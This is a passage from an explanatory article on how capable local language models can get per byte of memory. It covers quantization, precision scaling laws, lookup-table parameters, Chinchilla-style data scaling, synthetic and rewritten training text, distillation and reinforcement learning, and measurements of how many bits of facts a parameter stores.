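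At 1 bit, even the careful method fails. Kim's software assigned 1 bit to twelve parts of the network, and raising them to 2 bits improved the model far more than the extra space would suggest, so Kim set 2 bits as the minimum for every layer. Files labelled "1-bit" are larger than the label implies. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running Alibaba's newest local model, lists one at 9.8 GB, an average of slightly over 2 bits per weight.

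Most people who run models at home already use about 4 bits per parameter, so they can gain only another factor of 1.6 by going down to 2.5. On a 32 GB card with a fifth of the memory left free, that raises the largest possible model from about 50 billion parameters to about 80 billion. At the densing law's pace of 11-fold a year, about ten weeks of ordinary progress would bring the same benefit, and quantization can provide it only once.

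### Precision scaling laws

Whether the saving will last depends on how future developers train their models. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024), which started this line of research, found that training at low precision acts like having fewer parameters. It also found that quantizing a finished model harms its performance more if the model was trained on more text, and that past some point further training makes the quantized model worse.

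Later researchers wrote the first finding as a change to the usual scaling law. In the version that *QuEST* (2025) uses, with E for the loss that no model can avoid,

L = A·(N·eff(P))^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

Here a model with N parameters trained at P bits has an effective size of N × eff(P) parameters. M bytes of memory hold 8M/P parameters, so the best precision is the one with the highest eff(P)/P. As an invented example, suppose eff is 1 at 16 bits, 0.7 at 4 bits and 0.3 at 2 bits. Then 16 GB holds 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, 32 billion at 4 bits or 64 billion at 2 bits, with effective sizes of 8 billion, about 22 billion and about 19 billion respectively. In *QuEST*'s experiments, the best precision was around 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3, although training stayed stable down to 1 bit. Those experiments rounded both the weights and the intermediate values that pass between layers, which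 is harder than rounding weights alone.

The formula is only approximate. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the version from Kumar and colleagues predicted results poorly at low precision. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its much simpler mathematical model, rounding errors reduce the effective number of parameters if they have a fixed size, but not if they are proportional to the value being rounded, as they roughly are in floating-point formats.

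The finding about training data matters more for a ceiling, because if the longer training that makes small models denser also makes their weights harder to compress, some of the gain is lost when density is measured per byte. Intuitively, a lightly trained model hasn't learned much that depends on the exact values of its weights. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) makes this point about severely under-trained models, where rounding noise hardly alters the learned features. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports Ouyang and colleagues' finding that under-trained and larger models withstand quantization better.

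Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute that the amount of data is the cause. They quantized checkpoints saved during the training of six families of open models. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the error from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), as is normal at the end of training. The researchers then trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. Once the learning rate had come down, the errors were similar regardless of the number of tokens. They also reduced the error, for example by averaging several checkpoints.

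*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit models widened with more data, even when training included the rounding. *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, a 2026 conference paper, fits a single formula in which models that train for too long get worse under compression. But most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than anyone would run for serious work. Qwen3.8-27B, a full-scale commercial model from 2026, still performed well at 2.5 bits, so if heavy training does make models fragile, the effect has not yet been much of a problem for local users.

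### Pruning, and reading experts from disk

Pruning deletes parameters. If the model's score doesn't drop, density rises by definition, but memory use may fall by less than the parameter count. Suppose a developer sets half of a model's weights to zero, wherever they lie. The file must still record which ones remain, which takes one bit per original weight. At 16 bits per weight, the average falls to 0.5 × 16 + 1 = 9 bits. At 4 bits it falls only to 3, which quantization can reach without deleting anything, and at 2.5 bits it falls only to 2.25. Deleting whole layers or experts avoids this overhead but does more damage, and developers usually have to retrain the model afterwards.

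Another option is to keep the whole model but leave most of it on disk. If the model is a mixture of experts, only the experts that the router selects need to be read into memory. In July 2026, a demonstration called Colibrì ran a 1.5 TB model on a machine with 25 GB of RAM. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, calls the demonstration slow but a start.

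The speed formula for memory also applies to disks. A fast consumer SSD reads perhaps 10 GB a second, compared with 1,800 GB a second for the memory of an RTX 5090. If a very large model needs 10 GB of expert weights from the disk for each token, it writes at most one token a second, and 6,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 minutes. Keeping the most frequently used experts in RAM helps somewhat. Loading the others in advance is difficult because the router chooses the experts for a layer only after the previous layer has finished. This speed may be acceptable for someone who can leave a question running overnight, but an agent that has to write hundreds of thousands of tokens would need days.

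### Lookup tables

A newer design stores some parameters on disk, and the model needs to read very few of them for each token. DeepSeek introduced it in January 2026 under the name Engram, and Alibaba's Qwen 4, whose local version was released on 3 December, also uses it. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains it with the phrase "New York City". When the model reaches "City", the software takes the last two tokens ("York City") and the last three ("New York City"). It puts each group through eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn the tokens into row numbers in a large table. It then fetches the sixteen rows, each containing 128 learned numbers, joins them into one list of 2,048 and passes it to an early layer of the network.

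Each token uses about one ten-millionth of the 20.5 billion parameters in Qwen 4's table. At 16 bits per parameter that is 4 KB, while the 3 billion active parameters in the rest of the model take 1.5 GB even at 4 bits. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching the rows before the network needs them. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team's account of the design that preceded Qwen 4, explains that the team put the table at the second layer so the fetch could overlap with the first layer's work.

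Keeping the table on disk therefore slows the model only slightly. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) tested a server running 128 simultaneous sessions, with the table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four disks and a small cache in memory. The server generated tokens 2.4% more slowly in chat and 3.4% more slowly in agent work than with the whole table in RAM. For home use, InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports about 127 tokens a second on a 24 GB RTX 3090, with the table in ordinary RAM or on an SSD.

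Whether this counts as higher density depends on which parameters are included. Alibaba calls the model 35B, but Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters, including the table and a small module that speeds up text generation. When the Qwen team enlarged the table and removed experts to keep the total number of parameters the same, benchmark scores showed no clear improvement. In DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), however, a 27-billion-parameter model with a table beat an ordinary mixture of experts on long-document tests after the same amount of training computation. The Qwen team's results suggest that a parameter in a table adds no more capability than one in an expert, but it can be kept in much cheaper storage.

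Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) also point out in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* that moving a table out of the accelerator's memory doesn't reduce the total storage it needs. They compressed the table of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 2 bits per value, which shrank it from 203 GB to 51 GB without changing the model's average score over 40 tasks. A file of that size fits easily on the SSD of an ordinary gaming PC, where it uses none of the graphics memory that limits what people can run. Much larger tables remain out of reach at home, such as the one with 328 billion parameters in Alibaba's biggest model (Guyot, 2026, *Qwen4-Max*).

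Tables seem to help more with facts than with reasoning. When Han and colleagues made every lookup in the DeepSeek model return zero, its score fell from 44.2 to 20.9 on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, but only from 96.4 to 95.8 on school mathematics problems. But a third model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, had its scores collapse on nearly every test without its table. Removing a table from a model that learned to rely on it is a harsher test than training a model without one.

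The Qwen team did train the same network both without a table and with tables of increasing size. A table with 50 times as many entries as the model's vocabulary raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.5 to 37.3, but one with 200 times as many raised it only to 35.3. The score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, rose from 66.9 with no table to 72.1 at 50 times and 74.9 at 200 times.

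## How much can better data and teaching by larger models add?

Developers can make a model more capable without adding parameters by training it on more text, on better text or on the output of a stronger model. All three methods have produced large gains, but the evidence suggests that they mainly bring a small model closer to a limit set by its size. The gains are larger in particular skills, such as mathematics, than in general text prediction.

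### More text at a fixed size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this equation to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the full equation, A/N^α is the size term, B/D^β is the data term, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers call this equation the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model trained to test it. Xiao and colleagues used the same form for their reference models, but without E.

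Training on more text shrinks only the data term, so the loss of a model with N parameters can't fall below E + A/N^α unless the developer changes the architecture, the training method or the kind of text.

The floor is easier to judge as a model size. Suppose a developer could train a 30-billion-parameter model, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, on unlimited text. The point of comparison is a compute-optimal model, which gets the lowest possible loss from a given amount of training computation. Hoffmann and colleagues put the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget.

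The answer depends heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from a figure in the original paper and fitted the equation again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. With their constants, the size term for 30 billion parameters is

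482.01 ÷ (3 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.109

A compute-optimal model with M parameters trains on 20M tokens, so it has a data term as well. It matches the smaller model when

482.01/M^0.3478 + 2085.43/(20M)^0.3658 ≈ 0.109

The solution is about 190 billion parameters, or about 1 trillion with the published constants. The table also shows a more realistic case, in which the 30-billion-parameter model trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 did.

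| Constants | Size term at 30 billion | Matches after 15 trillion tokens | Matches with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.111 | about 150 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Published, before rounding | 0.114 | about 135 billion | about 690 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.109 | about 95 billion | about 190 billion |

The size term is nearly the same under all three sets of constants, but they give different values for how much the larger comparison model loses by training on limited text. The estimates are so sensitive to the constants that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounts for most of the difference between 690 billion and 1 trillion. The estimates are much closer together at 15 trillion tokens, so the law is a better guide to realistic training runs than to the limit.

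Part of the spread also comes from the 20-token rule. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the published constants actually favour about 70 tokens per parameter, so by those constants a model with only 20 is short of text. If each comparison model uses the best ratio according to its own constants, a simple formula gives the factor k by which it must be larger than the model with unlimited text:

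k = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

The formula follows because, at the best ratio, the data term is α/β times the size term. It gives a factor of about 10 with the published constants (roughly 300 billion parameters in the example) and about 7 with the refit (roughly 200 billion). The factor is the same for a model of any size. So if the Chinchilla law holds, unlimited text improves a model at most as much as making it seven to ten times larger, which is about a year of progress at the densing law's pace.

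The true uncertainty is probably wider than that. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training run. The curves' predictions of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this disagreement arose because the standard method optimized poorly, but even near-perfect fits in an artificial example disagreed by a factor of 75. The 20-token rule has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the rule.

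One theory predicts even less benefit from extra text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a law in which only the larger of the size and data terms counts, so extra text stops helping once the data term falls below the size term. Experiments with small models don't show this sudden stop. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and fitted a smooth curve to their losses. The curve predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens, ten times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, to within about 0.4%.

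### Why a small model loses accuracy

One proposed cause of the size term is crowding inside the model. A model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width, typically a few thousand. Each list acts as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. The vocabulary alone has more than 50,000 tokens, and the model must also represent concepts, so these features have to share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. When one feature is active, others that point in a similar direction become slightly active too, and this interference causes errors.

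Geometry limits how far a model can avoid the problem. In a plane, three directions can't all be at right angles, and the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. In general, if a model packs ν features into m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. For three features in a plane this is 0.5. For 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions it is only 0.015, which is close to 1/√m. The error from interference depends on the square of the overlap, so it should fall in proportion to 1/m.

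Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a toy model that compressed a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructed the list from them. When they discouraged superposition, the model kept the most common features and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on how common the dropped features were. When they encouraged it, the model kept every feature, and its loss fell roughly as 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies.

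They then examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Overlaps in the models' output layers also shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depended on size fell as 1/m^0.91. The Chinchilla models gave a similar exponent of 0.88. The number of parameters in those models grew as m^2.52, so doubling the width takes almost six times as many parameters and should roughly halve the interference.

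The match is good, but it doesn't prove that superposition causes the size term. The toy model lacks the layers that do most of a language model's processing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those layers must also contribute to the loss. If they are right about superposition, though, even a perfectly trained small model makes errors that more text cannot remove. A better design might still reduce them. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, and they cite a recent architecture that seems to benefit from it.

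### Filtered and rewritten text

The early case for better training text came from Microsoft's phi models, small models trained partly on synthetic "textbooks" that other language models wrote to explain things clearly. As Kang and colleagues recount, the phi-4 team argued that such text especially helps reasoning once ordinary web text has begun to give diminishing returns. The team also acknowledged that models trained this way recall facts less well and are more likely to invent them. But phi's benchmark scores alone could not separate the effect of the textbooks from that of other choices in how the models were built and trained.

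Controlled experiments have since supported rewriting existing text more than writing new textbooks. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. A seven-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia, turning them into questions and answers, or writing new textbooks on similar subjects.

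Kang and colleagues found that replacing a third of the web text with rewritten pages let models reach the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training at the larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. The speed-up may be smaller for commercial developers, because the comparison was with unfiltered web pages and they already filter theirs.

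Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, made the harder comparison with filtered text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. A classifier had rated some of the web pages for educational value.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with low educational ratings | 8.83 |
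| Web pages with high educational ratings | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best filtered collection | 13.77 |
| Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection | 10.33 |
| Half highly rated pages, half pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Filtering brought the largest gain, and rewriting added 1.54 points to the best filtered result. Increasing the model from 1.2 to 6.2 billion parameters, with the same rewritten text, also added 1.54 points. By this measure, rewriting helped about as much as a fivefold increase in size, but the comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting because the larger model was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter, far too few to make good use of its size. The tests also included word problems and questions about tables, so practice with similar formats may explain some of the improvement.

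The model that does the rewriting can be small, which makes the method cheap and widely available. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.31 with a one-billion-parameter rewriter and 14.76 with a 27-billion-parameter one from the same family. Kang and colleagues found that eight billion parameters worked better than three billion, but 70 billion brought no further improvement. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company that prepares training data, suggests this is because rewriting a page doesn't require much knowledge of the world. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn, rather than from knowledge passed on by a stronger model.

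### Whether better text lowers the floor

Two proposed extensions of the Chinchilla law disagree about this. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a measure of data quality, Q, to the data term only:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

Under this law, better text has the same effect as more text. A small model reaches its floor sooner, but the floor doesn't change. In *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026), by contrast, a property of the data affects both the data term and the floor. With its fitted constants, raising that property by 10% lowers the floor by about 0.14, which is more than the whole size term in the 30-billion-parameter example. Some of that drop may only mean that certain kinds of text are easier to predict.

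When Kang and colleagues fitted the full equation to each mixture, they also found a lower floor, E, for nearly every mixture with synthetic text than for web pages alone. But a given test text is equally unpredictable whatever a model has trained on, so the true value of E can't depend on the training mixture. The fitted value probably includes a penalty for training on text that differs from the test text. It is also extrapolated to infinite model size and infinite data, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found such estimates unreliable.

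Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a limit directly in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of real web text, trained it for as long as that helped, and looked for the lowest loss it could reach on other web pages. Repeating the real text gave a loss of 3.55. Adding up to 32 rewritten versions of each page reduced it to 3.41, where it levelled off.

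They improved on this by combining the synthetic text into very long documents. One version joined all the rewrites of a page and put the original at the end. Another split the original into pieces and inserted generated reasoning that led from each piece to the next. The better version lowered the loss by roughly another 0.07, and its advantage was still growing as the number of generated passages increased.

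Kim and colleagues convert these gains into the amount of real text that would have had the same effect. Simple rewriting had the same effect as 1.48 times as much real text, and the best method had the same effect as 1.8 times as much. In this experiment, rewriting therefore lowered the limit for a fixed supply of text only as far as a moderate amount of extra text would have. That fits the view that good data brings a model closer to its size floor without changing the floor. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic passages, so some of the benefit may have come from its greater knowledge, although Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the gains.

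All these floors concern the average loss on general text, but few people choose a local model for how well it predicts general text. If a developer trains a small model mostly on mathematics and code, more of its limited capacity goes to those subjects and less to everything else. Better data can therefore raise the best score that a model of a given size can reach on a chosen skill, even if it can't lower the floor for general text. The phi-4 team reported better reasoning and weaker factual knowledge, which looks like this trade-off. The controlled experiments used models with at most about six billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which is too little to show how far the trade-off can go.

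### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. In its original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary training text shows only that "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and the remaining 4% to everything else, which also tells the student which wrong answers are plausible. Training minimizes

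−Σ p(a) · ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Each token of text carries more information this way, but the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which usually means having its weights.

A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. This works with any teacher whose answers the developer can read, including one that runs only as an online service. But because the student trains only on the teacher's answers, it learns little about recovering from its own mistakes partway through a long answer.

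To fix this, a developer can have the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. For each token the student wrote, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same token, and training steers the student away from tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. It takes more computation, because the student has to generate new answers throughout training and the teacher has to score them all.

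### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, carried out the largest controlled study of the probability method. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They summarized the results in this equation:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T/(d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

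L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and L̃_S is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, different from those in the Chinchilla law. Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall, the loss added by imitating the teacher imperfectly. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or learns from more tokens. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

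A better teacher therefore has a lower loss but leaves the student with a larger shortfall. With invented numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 might leave a shortfall of 0.20, so the student ends up at 2.80. A better teacher, at 2.4, might leave a shortfall of 0.30 and a student at 2.70. An even better teacher, at 2.2, might leave a shortfall of 0.55, and the student would be back up at 2.75. Busbridge and colleagues observed this pattern, known as the capacity gap, in experiments. They also found that the teacher's size mattered only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss.

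The best teacher for a small local model is itself fairly modest, so a stronger frontier model is not automatically a better teacher. A larger student should do best with a stronger teacher. A developer can work around the gap between a frontier model and a small student by training a medium-sized model as the teacher, at extra cost.

The study also found that distillation doesn't lower the size floor. Given enough text, ordinary training always did at least as well, and with unlimited text both methods brought a student of a given size to the same loss. Distillation was better only when the student had a limited training budget and the teacher already existed or had other uses. Companies with frontier models usually meet the second condition because they have already built the teacher. But these results concern how well models predict English web text, and skills such as multi-step mathematics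 may behave differently.

### What DeepSeek's students learned

The best-known evidence on reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose 671-billion-parameter R1 model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. The fine-tuned Qwen models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

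The seven-billion-parameter student scored 92.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 55.5% on the harder AIME competition. On mathematical tests, even the smallest student beat models that don't write a chain of thought. The 32-billion-parameter student, which fits on a gaming graphics card at 4 bits per weight, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

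These are gains at a fixed size, because the students had as many parameters after the training as before. The training also used little text. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the whole set would contain about four billion tokens, while a modern base model is trained on trillions. So little text probably improved how the students used the knowledge they already had more than it added new knowledge. Their results on other subjects fit this explanation. The seven-billion-parameter student scored only 49.1% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. The students' skill also depends on writing long answers, which take time to generate on a home computer.

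Xiao and colleagues found much less benefit when they compared compressed models with the larger models they came from. Meta's Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion parameters and Nvidia's four-billion-parameter Minitron were all pruned and distilled from Llama-3.1-8B. All three had lower density than the original. Google distilled Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B from Gemma-2-27B, and only the 9B model was denser than its teacher. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the compressed models had too little training.

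This is consistent with DeepSeek's results, because DeepSeek improved models without shrinking them, while Xiao and colleagues studied base models that developers had made smaller. Distillation can still help when the smaller model has a lower density than the original. For example, an eight-billion-parameter model with a density of 2 performs like a reference model of 16 billion parameters. If a developer compresses it to four billion parameters and the density falls to 1.5, it still performs like a six-billion-parameter reference model, which is better than an ordinary four-billion-parameter model with a density of 1. Measuring what distillation adds for a home user would require comparing models of the same size trained with and without a teacher, which Xiao and colleagues did not do.

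### Getting past the teacher

Distillation trains a student model to behave like its teacher, so a perfect student would only equal it. Busbridge and colleagues did see some students beat their teachers, although their equation, with its positive constants, always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher. A capable student can also benefit if the developer keeps only the teacher's correct answers, but some of the information then comes from whoever or whatever checked them. A local model that learns from a frontier model is the weaker of the two, and it can't overtake the frontier model by imitation alone.

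Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with a reward for success. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the 4 that scored 1 and discourages the 12 that scored 0. Because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model isn't limited by a teacher's ability. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, this way without first showing it worked examples. It began to check and reconsider its answers, though its writing was harder to read and sometimes mixed languages.

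The method is hard to start with a weak model, because if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%. This may explain why DeepSeek found that distillation worked better for small models than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek released its distilled models without applying reinforcement learning to them, but expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

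## Is there a limit to the facts a parameter can hold?

Reinforcement learning can make a small model better at mathematics, but practice can't teach it facts such as when a particular museum opened. It has to store such facts in its parameters. Experiments put their storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which may help explain why newer open-weight models recall rare facts no better than older ones of the same size. There is therefore good evidence of a density ceiling for factual knowledge. A small model can get around much of this limit by looking facts up, but it needs skill to do that well.

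### Why facts take up space

A model can multiply 347 by 29 without having seen the answer, because one short procedure covers every multiplication. But no procedure gives the year a university opened, so a model has to store it. If the model can infer only that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512. Other facts are partly predictable. The capital of a European country is usually a large city, for example, so storing which city it is takes fewer bits, though still some.

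*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives a limit by counting. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are K questions and each could have any of V answers, there are V^K possible sets of facts. A model that can learn any of these sets needs at least one setting for each, so

bW ≥ K · log₂ V

Storing the founding years of a million institutions takes about 9 million bits, and therefore at least 560,000 parameters at 16 bits each. The proof does not depend on how the model works or is trained, so the limit also applies to any future architecture or training method. A 15 GB file can never hold more than 15 GB of arbitrary facts. Only experiments can show how close real models come to this limit.

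### Two measurements of capacity

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of fictional people. They picked each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so one person's details were no help in guessing another's. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and their training data covered about 10,000 to 10 million people. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct details and converted the result into bits.

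When the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best of them stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A model's depth and its design (GPT-2, Llama or Mistral) made little difference. After training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the facts they had stored about the other half to answer questions about them.

Other conditions reduced the capacity, some of them drastically:

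| Condition | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven-eighths of the text useless | about 0.05 |

The useless text in the last row was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Starting every useful biography with a special marker reduced the damage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by adding the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to each web page in the training text.

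The 4-bit figure matters most for home computers. A 15 GB file can hold 15 billion parameters at 8 bits or 30 billion at 4 bits. By these measurements, the 8-bit model would store 3.75 GB of facts and the 4-bit model only about 2.6 GB, despite having twice as many parameters. But Allen-Zhu and Li used an early quantization method on small models that they had filled to capacity. Newer methods probably do better, though the evidence for their progress comes from coding and mathematics tests, which are a poor measure of stored facts.

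In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure by using random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to write the string down with the model's help. Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved as memorized.

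The number of memorized bits rose with the number of strings, then leveled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it leveled off at about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings. The models averaged around 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing.

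Differences between the two tasks probably explain some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Memorizing a string means repeating it exactly, while the biographies were worded in many different ways, and a model needs some of its parameters to handle varied English. Both figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best use of the parameters. But an 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, four times what Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so better storage could bring at most a one-time, several-fold increase in the ceiling.

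At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters can hold 60 billion bits, or 7.5 GB of facts, and a model with 1 trillion parameters can hold 250 GB. Even the smaller model could store the facts about more than a billion of the fictional people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, about 20 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. That estimate is little more than an informed guess. Real 7-billion-parameter models hold far less, because they also use parameters for language and reasoning, and because most facts appear in their training text far fewer than 1,000 times.

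### Rare facts in real models

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier asks for facts like the capital of Portugal, and a middle one asks when a university in Taiwan opened. Many of the hardest questions ask about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li sorted the questions using six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to a frontier model. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and questions that none of the models could answer went into the seventh tier.

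Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose in a straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, so a trillion-parameter model should score about 24 points higher than one with 30 billion. The line is so straight partly because each of the test's seven tiers changes from nearly impossible to nearly trivial around a different model size, and the seven overlapping S-curves add up to something close to a line.

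For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number of active ones (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This agrees with the fictional biographies experiment, where a mixture of 32 experts used under a tenth of its parameters at a time but stored nearly as much as a dense model of the same total size. A mixture of experts therefore doesn't reduce the memory needed to store facts, whereas a lookup table can keep them on disk.

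The finding that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size comes from an equation that Bojie Li fitted to 100 open-weight models:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

N is the number of parameters and β₂ is the monthly improvement at a fixed size. If the densing law applied to these questions, β₂ would be about +0.0129, or 15 percentage points a year. The fitted value was +0.0013, which is not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to +0.0033). Even at the top of that interval, the size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of only about 1.8 a year, compared with 11 under the densing law.

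Published scores on other tests show the same split. At a fixed size, open-weight models gained about 2 points a month on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. They gained 0.03 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, although only ten models had published scores on that test.

Turning on chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and the benefit disappeared on the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model find facts it has stored, but it can't add new ones.

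Models also recalled facts better when the training text was likely to have stated them more often. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models got names right 73% of the time but founding years only 47%. Few of the thousands of pages that name a famous bridge mention when it opened. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store less when they see each fact fewer times.

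### What a replication confirmed

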